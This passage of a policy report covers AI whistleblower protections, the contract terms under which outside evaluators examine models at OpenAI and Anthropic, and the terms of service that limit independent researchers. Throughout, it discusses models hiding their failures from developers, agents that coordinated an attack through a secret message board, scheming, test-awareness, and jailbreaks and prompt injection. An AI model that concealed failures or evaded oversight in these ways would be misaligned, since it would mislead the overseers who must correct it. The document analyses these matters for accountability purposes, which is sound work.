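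OpenAI's months of silence about the German wiki site support the letter's claim that not all companies will reliably volunteer bad news. Google's disclosure of its training accident shows that some companies do volunteer it, but the letter's argument doesn't require that every company stay silent.

Hired evaluators, outside researchers and victims have all brought incidents to light, but they mostly see what a company shows them or what a model has already done to people. If a company keeps a dangerous test result internal, only its staff can report it. In other industries, whistleblowers bring 40% of fraud to light and internal audits only 16.5%, according to AIWI's *AI Whistleblowing Law Best Practice Guide* (2026). Fraud is a different problem, but the figures make it plausible that formal checks miss much of what colleagues notice.

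Even if every step of the argument is right, it doesn't follow that staff should be free to tell the public, since reporting to a secure government office might be enough. The letter's demands on this point were fairly moderate. It asked companies to stop using non-disparagement agreements, encourage open criticism, and set up an anonymous process for taking concerns to the board, regulators and a suitable independent organisation. It also asked them not to retaliate against people who went public after other channels had failed, and said staff should remain free to go public until an adequate process existed.

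The signatories revealed little about specific dangers. Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* found their charges thin but suggested that the agreements they complained about in the letter might explain why. That is possible, but it makes the letter hard to test, because people with nothing alarming to reveal would have said much the same.

### Trust inside the company

Joshua Achiam, then a research scientist at OpenAI, objected that safety work depends on people sharing information in confidence, and TIME reported that he called the letter "a massive crack in that foundation". A safety team needs engineers to admit mistakes and executives to share plans early. If they fear that a colleague will go to the press, they will tell the safety team less, and it will catch fewer problems.

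This objection is serious because a right to warn is of little use to staff who no longer hear about problems. William Saunders, a former OpenAI safety researcher who signed the letter, told TIME that accountability requires information about wrongdoing to get out. In his view, the public shouldn't have to work out which chief executive has the best character. His answer doesn't refute Achiam's concern about candour inside the company, but it does show that protecting that candour would deny outsiders information they need to hold the company accountable.

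How much a disclosure damages trust also depends on who receives it. A confidential report to the attorney general about a serious danger betrays far fewer confidences than an interview. Laws protect accountants and nurses who make such reports, and their colleagues still talk to them. A company's own conduct can also damage trust, as the three researchers whom OpenAI dismissed in October 2026 have argued.

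### Private safety groups and the press

No California or federal whistleblower law in the table protects an employee who goes to a journalist or a private safety organisation. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, whom Nolan quotes, thinks the law probably shouldn't protect disclosures to such organisations.

LawAI's earlier work gives reasons for this view. If the law protected every disclosure about frontier models, a company could obtain a rival's model weights by hiring one of the rival's employees, and developers would have less reason to invest in research. Publishing details of a dangerous capability could also help criminals or foreign governments reproduce it. A government office can receive the same details with less risk if it has good security.

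One reply is that governments may not act. Koch, Turner and Scorah write in their article on the dismissals that under voluntary self-policing "any frontier AI company shares only what it wants and hides the rest", and they add that when members of Congress asked OpenAI about other incidents, it refused to tell them. This is a good argument against leaving disclosure to the companies, but it doesn't quite answer Bullock, who would protect the employee who went to the government instead.

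A better reply is that an official who receives a transcript may lack the expertise to tell whether the model was deceiving anybody, and many of the people who could tell work at private organisations. A legislature could let the receiving office consult outside experts under confidentiality agreements. It could also approve a short list of organisations that meet security requirements and have no commercial interest, and protect reports to them. Bullock's objection is much weaker against a short list than against a right to confide in any group that calls itself a safety organisation.

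Disclosures to the press are harder to fit into such a scheme, because the press exists to publish. Yet press coverage made OpenAI drop its lifetime ban on criticism by former employees within about a week. The published documents were contracts, which gave nobody a dangerous capability. An employee who leaks evidence of misconduct to a newspaper may do the public a service, and a blanket rule against protecting her would treat leaking an exit agreement the same as leaking instructions for making a weapon.

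### A ladder of recipients

A common compromise is for the employee to report inside the company first, go to a regulator if that fails, and go to the public only as a last resort. Each step needs a stronger justification because it reaches people who are less able to keep a secret.

The lowest step is usually the quickest, since a manager can postpone a release the same day, but it isn't always safe. Leopold Aschenbrenner, whom OpenAI dismissed in 2024 for alleged leaking, had given the board a memo about the company's security. By his account, reported on Zvi Mowshowitz's blog thezvi, OpenAI explicitly told him it wouldn't have fired him without the memo. If so, he was punished for using the most discreet channel available. SB 53 would now protect the writer of such a memo, but only if the writer was a covered employee and the security weakness created a catastrophic risk or violated the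 law.

An employee shouldn't have to exhaust internal channels before approaching a regulator, because her manager may be the problem and an internal report can give the company time to find out who is complaining. SB 53 and the federal bill both let her go straight to the authorities. Somewhat oddly, SB 53 protects reports to the attorney general but doesn't name the Office of Emergency Services, which receives the companies' own incident reports. California's general whistleblower law protects staff who report violations to that office, but not those who report a danger that breaks no law.

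The EU directive has the clearest rule for the top of the ladder. It protects a person who tells the public about a breach in either of two situations:

- She has reported it to the authorities, with or without telling her employer first, and they have taken no appropriate action within the time allowed.
- She has reasonable grounds to believe that the breach may pose an imminent or obvious danger to the public interest, or that going to the authorities would lead to retaliation or have little prospect of success, for example because somebody might destroy the evidence.

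The exception for imminent danger matters a great deal for AI because the authorities normally have three months to report back, and a company can finish testing a model and release it well within that time. Without the exception, an employee who reported a danger to the authorities might have to wait until after the model's release to warn the public.

The European rule is a sensible model for American law, which should also protect employees who disclose a danger that breaks no rule. The employee should have seen good evidence herself and should publish no more than people need to understand the warning. For example, she might give a regulator the complete transcripts, then tell the public only what kind of behaviour the tests found and that the company was going ahead anyway.

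Some public warnings reveal no confidential information. In September 2026 the researcher Jacob Coxon quit Anthropic and warned that AI could become too powerful for humans to control. Reuters' *'AI could kill all humans'* (2026) reports that lawmakers responded by calling for new rules. The Straits Times' *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon to appear at New York City hearing* (2026) reports that the speaker of the city council, who had urged AI whistleblowers to testify, then invited him to a hearing. An employee who only wants to express a general fear can also do so publicly without going through other reporting channels first, unless a non-disparagement clause binds her.

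The engineer with three hidden failures would have a weak case for going public. The behaviour is worrying, but nobody is in immediate danger and she hasn't yet tried the board or the attorney general. Her case would be much stronger if the company were about to put the model in charge of a hospital's drug orders, had ignored her report, and had told the hospital that the model never hid its mistakes. Even then, neither SB 53 nor the proposed federal bill would protect her if she called a newspaper. She would do better to talk to a lawyer and then the attorney general before going public.

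## Evaluators hired by the company and their right to publish

An employee who wants outsiders to judge a test result usually has to break her contract or find a law that overrides it, but an outside evaluator can sometimes read the same transcripts and publish a report on them with the company's permission. Some of these evaluators refuse payment, so "hired" is slightly inaccurate, but they all work at the company's invitation, and their contracts largely determine what the public learns from them.

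### Four contract terms

Discussions of these contracts often run together access, editorial control, the publication right and the redaction right.

Access is permission to see and use the company's internal materials, such as models, logs and documents, and to question the people who can explain them. Poor access weakens a report by keeping evidence from the evaluator. For example, an evaluator that receives only the finished model will never see the three hidden failures in 100 runs, because those runs used an earlier version. It may not even know that the test took place.

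Editorial control is the power to decide what a report concludes and how to word it. A company with that power can change "the model hid its failures" to "the model sometimes misreported its results". Both sentences are accurate, but the first is much more likely to worry a legislator. Evaluators can keep editorial control and still let the company comment on a draft, which gives the company a weaker influence over the wording.

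A publication right lets the evaluator publish its findings without the company's approval of the conclusions. If the evaluator lacks this right, the company can block a report even when the evaluator has complete editorial control over its contents. This veto can mislead the public even if every published report is accurate. Suppose evaluators write ten reports, seven reassuring and three alarming, and the company blocks two of the alarming ones. Readers then see eight reports, of which seven (88%) are reassuring, compared with 70% of all ten.

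A redaction right lets the company remove specified information before the evaluator publishes. This can leave a conclusion in the report without the evidence for it. If a report finds serious concealment but the company has removed the transcripts, readers have to trust the evaluator's reading of them.

A contract may let an evaluator work in the company's office but not publish, or let it publish freely but give it almost nothing to examine. In either case, it helps readers a great deal if the evaluator can at least describe the limits. Apollo Research, which tests whether models scheme against their developers, calls this "meta-transparency". *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes Apollo's right to explain its working conditions publicly as an essential part of its agreement with OpenAI.

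### Payment and the next invitation

Evaluators take different approaches to payment. Apollo Research generally asks for a fair market price. According to its *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025), it refuses fees that depend on the outcome, takes no separate grants or investments from companies it evaluates, and excludes staff with a financial interest in the company concerned. METR is funded by donations, although AI companies also give it free model access and tokens. OpenAI offers to pay all its assessors, and some decline.

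A ban on outcome-based fees prevents the most blatant form of bribery, but an evaluator paid a fixed fee would still want another contract. Refusing payment doesn't remove this conflict of interest, because the company also decides which evaluators get access again.

*Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, from the nonprofit research lab Transluce, says that neither the lab nor its staff will accept payment for the pilot, though OpenAI covers computing, devices and workspace. Transluce and OpenAI intend to follow up in early 2027 with broader and deeper access, but they haven't settled the terms. The planned follow-up is welcome, but Transluce may still be negotiating it while writing its first report.

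METR has acknowledged this kind of pressure. It wrote that its work depends on strong relationships with companies, and that this influenced the design of its *Frontier Risk Report* exercise with four companies. For example, it offered participants a "silent exit", which let them drop out without readers being told. Such an exit may make the published record look better than it should, much as a veto would.

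Evaluators also have a reason to be strict, since a developer gains little from the approval of an organisation that nobody believes. But this incentive only works if outsiders can tell when an evaluator has become lenient, and they usually see only the evidence the company lets them see.

### Testing under company review

The earliest outside tests were short and informal. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), where METR began as a team, examined GPT-4 before its release in 2023. *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, a forum post, quotes ARC as saying that it would have needed to test the final version and fine-tune it (train it further) itself to judge the launch model's dangerous abilities reliably. The post also quotes METR's view that evaluators should have formal arrangements and commitments about access.

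Access improved over the next two years, but the publication terms stayed strict. In the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025), OpenAI reported giving outside assessors early checkpoints of its o3 model (snapshots saved during development) as well as the candidates for launch.

OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) includes extracts from the company's contracts. An assessor could use its work in academic publications only if the use was non-commercial, disclosed no confidential information, and had OpenAI's written approval. Confidential information included the terms of the contract and the outputs of any model that OpenAI had not released by the proposed publication date.

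Under that contract, an evaluator with the file on three hidden failures would have needed OpenAI's consent to publish even the rate. Without consent, the evaluator couldn't have explained which clause prevented publication. OpenAI said it reviewed publications for confidentiality and factual accuracy, and it approved several, including METR's report on GPT-5. Those are decent reasons for a review, but requiring written approval still let OpenAI block publication.

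Anthropic's terms for METR gave the company similar power. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic shared both redacted and unredacted drafts, so METR could see what the redactions hid from ordinary readers. When Jurkovic and colleagues reviewed the August 2026 risk report for METR, Anthropic could veto the review or redact any part of it, but did neither. METR made minor changes to wording and methodology after feedback, but kept all its conclusions.

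Anthropic deserves some credit for this restraint. But a single review doesn't show how a company would use a veto when more was at stake, and the reviewers knew about the veto while they were writing.

METR had already tried a freer arrangement. One week before it planned to publish the *Frontier Risk Report* in May 2026, it sent the participating companies a courtesy draft without asking for approval, then made minor edits in response to their comments. METR had also removed some details that supported its main claims, without flagging each removal, because it judged that they didn't matter enough to the conclusions. It admits that this judgement was subjective. When an evaluator says that a report lost nothing important, it is therefore relying on its own judgement of what is important.

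### Why evaluators wanted to work inside

Better publication rights can't fix a test of the wrong thing. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives three reasons why testing the final model shortly before release falls short:

1. Some of the worst risks may arise while the company uses the model internally, long before release.
2. Many risks depend on the company's procedures and controls as much as on the model.
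3. Models may recognise that they are in a test and behave differently.

An embedded evaluator works inside a developer, with access like that of its staff, and can look at all of this. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) points out that regulators of banks, nuclear plants and meat producers already inspect on site. It dates the first embedded assessment of a frontier developer to March 2026, when one METR employee spent three weeks examining part of Anthropic's internal monitoring.

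The Hugging Face breach led to the second investigation. Two METR employees, Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, who was contracting with METR, worked at OpenAI for a total of six days. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) came out on August 26. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) says it is 91 pages long and focuses on the secret message board the agents used to organise the attack.

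Limited access hindered the investigation more than redaction, which did little damage. The report states that, apart from the removals it explicitly notes, OpenAI took out nothing important to its conclusions. Charnock and colleagues note that the investigators couldn't query the model involved or directly access the relevant infrastructure data. The investigators also had so much material to analyze that they had to delegate substantial parts of the work to AI agents, which were often unreliable.

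OpenAI had also limited the evaluators to the events of July 7 to 13. Its own 37-page report, published the same day as theirs, covered what happened before the attack and in the days afterwards. The evaluators' report was nearly unredacted, but it left out the most important question, which was whether executives had ignored earlier warnings about monitoring, as two employees reportedly believed. Readers would have had to rely on the company's account for that.

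Nor did the investigation settle how freely staff could talk to evaluators, which became a central issue in OpenAI's October dismissals.

### The pledges of September 2026

In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company was "unilaterally committing" to having embedded evaluators on an ongoing basis. OpenAI's Sam Altman responded by promising "employee-like access". Elon Musk of xAI and Satya Nadella of Microsoft expressed general support for the idea.

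On September 22, OpenAI published its principles for assessors. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company wants assessors to examine its safety cases. A safety case is a structured argument that the company is adequately managing the risks of an activity, and it must state its assumptions and the remaining risk. Assessors would check whether the evidence is sound, whether staff followed the conditions in the safety case, and whether training rewards deception.

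Under the same principles, a developer would get time to fix problems before the evaluator publishes them and could request redactions. A delay makes sense if the evaluator has found a way through a safeguard. It makes less sense if the evaluator has found that training rewards deception, because outsiders can't exploit that in the same way and the company may not be able to fix it quickly. A contract should therefore set a date after which the evaluator may publish even if the problem remains.

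Later that month both companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) summarises the relevant pledge as a promise to partner with independent external auditors or evaluators. A developer could keep a promise worded this way with a modest programme. Altman's pledge is more demanding because outsiders can compare what evaluators see with what employees see.

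When OpenAI announced its evaluators in November, it presented the programme as fulfilling its commitments under the accord. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) finds this plausible but notes that the company did not mention Altman's stronger promise.

### Anthropic's agreement with METR

Anthropic moved first, announcing on October 15 that it had begun giving a METR team employee-like access. According to a Japanese news report by 春夏冬 (2026), *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず*, the team's six members can use internal tools and systems almost as freely as the company's own risk-assessment staff. They also have company computers and office space.

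According to the same report, Anthropic has no veto over publication of METR's risk analysis. However, EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that Anthropic can require redactions of certain sensitive findings.

Anthropic had a veto over the METR review by Jurkovic and colleagues, but it came from the old terms, not the embedded arrangement. There has been some confusion about this, partly because the review came out on October 20, five days after Anthropic announced the new arrangement. METR had engaged the reviewers before the announcement, and it expected different terms for future work.

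METR's November assessment of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research shows what the redaction right covered in practice. METR explains that Anthropic could redact any non-public information in the published post. In return METR could disclose two things:

- whether Anthropic had used its redaction right
- whether any finding depended significantly on redacted information

After Anthropic had removed most of the best evidence, METR published a table of what it could and couldn't discuss. The table shows readers roughly what is missing, but some redactions were hard to describe clearly without revealing the information that Anthropic wanted removed.

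"Any non-public information" covers nearly everything an embedded evaluator learns, so Anthropic could in principle reduce a long report to a verdict and a list of gaps. METR would still have the right to publish, but readers would have little to check.

How much that matters depends on how far people can trust an expert's judgement without seeing the evidence behind it. People accept a short statement from an accountant because accountants follow settled rules. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that AI safety has no such rules yet. Companies rarely make standardised claims that someone could verify, and no settled methods exist for measuring whether a model might try to undermine human control. Cotra works at METR but wrote in a personal capacity.

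Cotra's argument is stronger for now. If experts interpret the same evidence differently, other researchers need to see it to test one team's conclusion. METR itself reported that much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations.

### OpenAI's four assessors

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on November 16, named Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Their tasks differ a good deal.

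Apollo has placed a team of six at OpenAI for four months. The team is studying whether training encourages models to subvert their developers' control, whether tests can provoke such behaviour, whether it has happened during internal use, and whether a model's reasoning would reveal it. Apollo will publish two reports.

METR is examining misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning training run so far, in which the model learns from rewards. METR may look at checkpoints, records of the model's attempts and monitoring records. It sets its own priorities within that run, subject to the agreed access and safety arrangements.

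Goodfire works on interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model. Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, who will use them to improve safety, but it will also publish some of them. Mowshowitz thinks this arrangement looks a lot like contract work. He cites a report in The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. Refusing that much money suggests some independence, but readers of Goodfire's reports should know about OpenAI's reported interest in buying it.

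Transluce has six weeks, starting in early December, to review OpenAI's internal alignment tests, which look for behaviour such as deception and manipulation. It can read raw chains of thought and many old transcripts, and use at least one of OpenAI's internal models. OpenAI has to approve the people Transluce sends. OpenAI also decides whether to grant more access, but Transluce will report what it asked for and what it got.

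The table compares the three agreements whose publication terms are clearest.

| | Anthropic and METR | OpenAI and Apollo Research | OpenAI and Transluce |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Close to that of Anthropic's own risk-assessment team | Selected models, training data and monitoring records, and approved staff | A handful of models, selected tests, many transcripts |
| Publication | METR publishes, and Anthropic has no veto | Apollo publishes two reports | Transluce publishes and has editorial control |
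| What the company may remove | Any non-public information | Confidential information, including evidence, but not just because a finding is unfavourable | Intellectual property and other non-public information |
| Extra restriction | | Nothing learned from staff without attestation or independent proof | No results about internal-only models |
| What the evaluator may say about the limits | Whether Anthropic redacted anything, and whether findings depended on it | How redactions and refused attestations affect its conclusions | Whether restrictions meaningfully affected its conclusions, and which access requests OpenAI declined |

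Under the terms in the table, OpenAI may "request" redactions, whereas Anthropic has a right to redact. The difference may be small, because OpenAI's process for disputes has no arbitrator outside its own structure. If Transluce objects to a redaction, it takes the matter to its contact at OpenAI, then to executives and to the Safety and Security Committee, an independent oversight committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Transluce can also approach the committee directly.

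None of these terms lets OpenAI veto a whole report by Apollo or Transluce, but the ban on publishing results about internal-only models has much the same effect for those models. If Transluce found the three hidden failures in such a model, it could report them to the Safety and Security Committee, which receives the complete, unredacted findings, but not to the public. If OpenAI then decided never to release the model, the public might never learn of the failures.

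Transluce agreed to the restriction before starting work, so OpenAI won't have to veto anything, which would embarrass it if people found out. To its credit, Transluce announced the restriction in advance.

### What staff tell evaluators

Under an unusual rule in Apollo's agreement, OpenAI keeps a list of employees whom Apollo's evaluators may talk to. If anyone else approaches them, the evaluators must involve OpenAI before any substantive discussion, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

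Apollo then can't publish information based on a conversation unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo may say so and explain how this limits its conclusions.

Suppose an approved engineer tells Apollo that a manager ordered her team to stop counting hidden failures. If Apollo searches the material it has access to and finds a written instruction, or a change to the counting program on the right date, it has independent proof and may publish the finding, subject to redaction. If the manager gave the order aloud and left no trace, Apollo needs OpenAI to confirm it. If OpenAI refuses, Apollo can report the refusal, but readers may not be able to guess what the engineer said.

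The rule has some merit. Engineers can misremember things or repeat gossip, and a single employee doesn't speak for the company. An attestation also puts OpenAI on record, so it can't later dismiss the statement as one person's opinion.

But evaluators need human sources most when nobody wrote anything down, and in those cases OpenAI's refusal is decisive. A request for attestation may also expose the source. If Apollo may talk to eight people and only two of them know about the counting program, OpenAI could quickly work out who talked. After the October dismissals, an employee has good reason to consider that risk before answering a question.

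Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that employees "help you find your blind spots". She thought only two of the four assessors really seemed allowed to talk to staff, and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to people who aren't on the list, and that it has a process for providing statements about things they learn informally.

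That process should have a deadline, and Apollo should be able to describe a refused claim in general terms. Readers would learn far more from "OpenAI declined to confirm an employee's account of how it counted failures" than from a note that an attestation was missing, and the description would reveal nothing about the model's design.

### How the agreements measure up

The AI Evaluator Forum, which publishes standards for AI evaluation, had proposed a yardstick before either company announced its terms. More than 100 people signed the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter of September 18, among them the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell. It sets five conditions:

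1. Evaluators are independent and keep full editorial control. The company doesn't own or govern them, has no other significant business with them, and makes no payment contingent on the findings.
2. The company embeds several organisations with different expertise and lets them publish their disagreements.
3. Evaluators can be open about their methods, findings, access and terms. They can communicate with the board without filtering. Redaction is time-limited and protects only critical interests in intellectual property, customer data, privacy, security and public safety.
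4. The company doesn't retaliate for unflattering findings, and evaluators have funding they can count on even after making them.
5. Evaluators get access equivalent to that of highly privileged employees, including candid one-on-one conversations.

OpenAI does well on the second condition, with four organisations that work on different problems. Anthropic has also engaged SecureBio and Accenture, and in October it was in early talks with several others, including Hugging Face.

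Anthropic comes much closer on access. Transluce states that its access is not comparable to "employee-level" or "employee-like" access, and Apollo calls its access rules "scoped". In September Apollo had argued that meaningful testing requires access equivalent to an employee's, so by its own standard the pilot is only a start. Its title, *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations*, also presents it as one.

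Transluce's chief executive, Jacob Steinhardt, signed the Forum's letter in a personal capacity, and two months later his organisation accepted weaker terms. This isn't necessarily hypocritical, because if Transluce had refused, the public would have learned nothing from its visit, and OpenAI might have picked a less demanding assessor. But the next developer may cite the pilot as normal practice. Publishing the terms in detail reduces that risk, as does Transluce's promise to document its working conditions under the Forum's AEF-1 standard.

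Both companies fall short on redaction. In November, Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and Transluce's agreement uses almost the same words, whereas the Forum would allow redaction only for a short list of critical interests. Apollo's terms are somewhat better because they bar removing a finding merely because it is unfavourable. But a company that dislikes a finding could still argue that the evidence is confidential, which will often be true.

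Transluce can report directly to the Safety and Security Committee, which partly meets the Forum's condition about boards. If the committee reads the full findings, it can't later claim that it didn't know about them. It can also ask executives about evidence that Transluce couldn't publish.

Nobody can judge the condition on retaliation until an evaluator publishes something that hurts the company. The most obvious way for the company to retaliate would be to quietly not renew the evaluator's contract, and it would be very hard to prove that this was retaliation. A contract for several years would help, as would a rule that a company must publicly explain why it has ended an evaluator's access.

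### How much of a report to publish

Charnock and colleagues lay out four options for disclosing an embedded assessment:

1. no information at all
2. a statement that the review took place
3. a summary report
4. a detailed report

They recommend the fourth, at least every three months. A detailed report would explain the scope, findings, evidence and uncertainties, and list any recommendations that the company hasn't acted on. The company would have a narrow right to redact sensitive information, and the evaluator would indicate whether redactions affected the conclusions. The company would also publish a response with a plan.

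A silent exit belongs at the bottom of this range. Apollo's two reports in four months would match the recommended pace if they contain enough evidence. METR's November assessment is harder to place because it explained its method and conclusions at length, but after the redactions it was more like a long summary on the main question.

Evaluators also withhold information themselves. Apollo starts every new project at its highest level of secrecy and requires a reason to lower it, because some of its research could help people do harm. When a detail is missing from an Apollo report, either Apollo or OpenAI may therefore have withheld it, and readers need to know which.

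The companies' case for limits is reasonable, though limited in scope. Anthropic says it wants to be publicly accountable but can't publish everything relevant to safety, for much the same security and commercial reasons given in its redaction policy. Evaluators are meant to fill the gap by reading the material and publishing "evidence and reasoned conclusions". OpenAI told NPR that embedded evaluation has no standards yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time.

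Companies also take on a new security risk when they let outsiders work on site, because those people will come across secrets unrelated to their task. Charnock and colleagues suggest vetting them, supervising their work, limiting what they take off the premises, and imposing cooling-off periods. Most of these measures don't affect the evaluator's report, so they are preferable to a broad right to redact it.

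Security and competition can justify removing a training method from a report, but they are a poor reason for a blanket ban on results about internal models. OpenAI may want to hide how many unreleased models it has or what they can do, but an evaluator could leave out the model's name and abilities and wait a few months before publishing. A competitor would then learn almost nothing useful from a result such as "One internal model hid its failures in 3 of 100 runs."

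## Outside researchers, terms of service and safe harbour

An outside researcher, who neither works for a developer nor evaluates models at its invitation, can still open an account and see what a model does. She has signed no confidentiality agreement, so she is freer to publish than an employee or invited evaluator with the same findings. But she can study only released models, and to open the account she must accept the terms of service, the company's standard contract with its users. These terms leave her fairly free to publish what a model produces but are much stricter about how she may test it.

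### Who owns an output

OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026) give the user whatever rights OpenAI has in an output. Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025) do the same, but only for users who comply with the rest of the contract. Google's *Gemini API Additional Terms of Service* state that Google won't claim ownership of generated content. These terms apply to developers who use an API, which lets a program send requests to a model.

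American courts and the US Copyright Office hold that copyright protects only human authorship, so often nobody owns a purely machine-written text. If a researcher breaks Anthropic's terms and loses her rights in a transcript, the company would usually have no copyright to stop her from publishing it, though it could still claim breach of contract. If an output reproduces somebody's film or novel, the film-maker or novelist has a copyright, but quoting the output for criticism is often lawful.

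Users may generally publish outputs. OpenAI forbids passing them off as human work and requires users to follow a separate publication policy, in which it has long welcomed research on its models' weaknesses. Anthropic's consumer terms are more restrictive, banning conduct that the company reasonably believes exposes it to harm of any kind, "including reputational harms". Read literally, this ban could cover an honest report that Claude hides its failures, making the ban a sort of non-disparagement clause for customers.

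That reading would probably fail in an American court. The Consumer Review Fairness Act of 2016 voids terms in standard contracts that stop customers from publishing honest reviews, and it expressly protects a "performance assessment" of a product. Congress was thinking of restaurants and hotels, so it isn't certain how a court would apply the law to AI research. Anthropic could remove the doubt by exempting honest criticism from the clause.

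### Tests the terms forbid

| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rights in outputs | The user's | The user's, if she complies with the terms | Google claims none |
| Getting around safeguards | Forbidden | Forbidden | Forbidden outside Google's own testing programmes |
| Usual penalty | Suspended or closed account | Suspended or closed account, possibly without notice | Removed content, or a suspended or closed Google account |

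Suppose a researcher wants to find out whether a released model hides its failures, as the unreleased model in the invented test did in 3 of 100 runs. She gives it 100 difficult but harmless tasks and checks its reports against what it did. She shouldn't do this with a script on the chat website, because OpenAI forbids automated extraction of outputs there and Anthropic allows bots only with its explicit permission or through the API. If she pays for API access, nothing in the terms obviously prevents the test. She may then publish the rate of hidden failures, the prompts and every transcript, far more than the company's own engineer could.

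A researcher who wants to know why a model hides its failures might try to trick it into revealing its hidden reasoning, or test whether it conceals more once a jailbreak has disabled its safeguards. Either method could break the developer's terms of service. OpenAI and Anthropic both forbid users to bypass protective measures. Google's terms, as quoted by the contract-tracking site ConductAtlas, are more explicit. They prohibit "jailbreaking, adversarial prompting, or prompt injection" except within the company's own safety and bug testing programmes. (Prompt injection means hiding instructions in material that a model will read, such as a web page.) So a researcher who wants to show that a safeguard fails needs permission from the company that built it.

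The terms also restrict what a researcher may build from her results. OpenAI and Anthropic both forbid using outputs to develop competing models. OpenAI's *Business Terms* let API customers train classifiers on outputs, but only if they don't distribute or sell the classifiers. A researcher who trained a detector of dishonest answers on OpenAI's outputs would need to check with the company before sharing it with colleagues.

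The companies have good reasons for such rules. Criminals can use the same jailbreaks as researchers, and automated extraction can help a rival copy a model. But the rules apply equally to people who want to exploit a weakness and people who want to report it.

### Suspensions and lawsuits

Companies look for breaches of their terms. Google's *Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy* says that automated systems and human reviewers search for misuse, including attempts to get around safety protections. A company loses almost nothing by suspending a researcher's account, and the suspension can end a research project the same day. At Google, the researcher may also lose her email, because the suspension can apply to her whole Google account.

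OpenAI and Anthropic let suspended users appeal, but the appeal goes to the company itself. Anthropic may delete a user's material once it closes the account, so a careful researcher keeps copies of her transcripts. Suing over an unfair ban is hardly worthwhile, because each company limits its liability to the greater of $100 and what the user paid it over the past twelve months (OpenAI) or six months (Anthropic).

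The companies can also go to court. Anthropic's users agree that breaking the usage rules causes irreparable harm and that they won't oppose an injunction. Judges still decide whether to grant one, but the clause would worry anyone who read it. OpenAI sends most disputes to private arbitration, with an exception for lawsuits to stop unauthorised use or abuse of its services.

A company that dislikes a publication may prefer to challenge the testing behind it. In 2023 X, formerly Twitter, sued the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a nonprofit that had collected posts from the site and published critical reports. X sued partly over how the group gathered its data, but it wanted compensation for the revenue it lost when advertisers left because of the reports. A federal judge in California dismissed the case in 2024, finding that X was trying to punish the group for its speech, and X appealed.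 Under this reasoning, a developer couldn't easily use a breach of its testing rules to win damages for an embarrassing article, though it could still close the author's account.

The artist Reid Southen found that the image generator Midjourney produced images that seemed to infringe copyright. In VentureBeat's *Experts call for legal ‘safe harbor’*, he said that the company had banned him three times, at a cost of nearly $300, and that the first ban came within eight hours of his investigating and posting the results. This is only his account, and the timing doesn't prove that publication caused the ban. But other researchers who hear about it may well decide to study something else.

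### Hacking and copyright law

The main American hacking law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, punishes people who access a computer without authorisation or exceed their authorised access, and companies can also sue under it. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court ruled that a police officer hadn't broken this law by looking up a licence plate for a bribe, because he was entitled to use the database, though not for that purpose. A researcher who types a jailbreak into her own account has a similar argument, since the company gave her access and she only broke its rules on use.

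Her argument could fail, because the court left open whether a contract alone can set the limits of authorised access. She would be in a weaker position if the developer banned her and she came back under another name. In *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), a federal appeals court held that a company had broken the hacking law by continuing to access Facebook after Facebook told it to stop. A test that took her into the developer's own servers would be riskier still.

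In 2022 the Justice Department announced that it would no longer prosecute good-faith security research under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. The policy doesn't bind private companies, and a later administration could withdraw it. It also may not cover much AI research. CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research* quotes Ilona Cohen, chief legal and policy officer of HackerOne, a platform that connects companies with people who hunt for flaws. She said the policy had reassured security researchers but "doesn't necessarily apply to all AI research". For example, a prosecutor might not regard testing whether a model hides its failures as security research, because that is a safety problem that doesn't let anybody break into a computer.

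Copyright law has a separate rule against bypassing technical locks on copyrighted works, such as software. The government considers exemptions every three years and has long allowed one for security research. In 2024 it refused a similar exemption for research on generative AI, reasoning that the researchers' difficulties came from the companies' control of their platforms rather than from the copyright rule. The same reasoning suggests that most prompting doesn't break the rule, so the refusal harms researchers less than it appears to. Researchers can ask again in 2027.

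A researcher who sends unusual prompts from her own account seems unlikely to go to prison, but no statute clearly protects her. The AI company could still sue her, and although it would probably lose, few students could afford to defend the case.

### Access programmes

Some researchers can get the company's permission. The available programmes differ in whom they admit, what they provide and how much silence they require.

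| Programme | Who gets in | What they receive | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Red Teaming Network | Experts whom OpenAI vets and then picks for each project | Paid work, sometimes on unreleased models | Projects are often confidential, some indefinitely |
| Anthropic's External Researcher Access Program | Applicants who work on AI safety and alignment | Free API credits | The published conditions have not included approval of papers |
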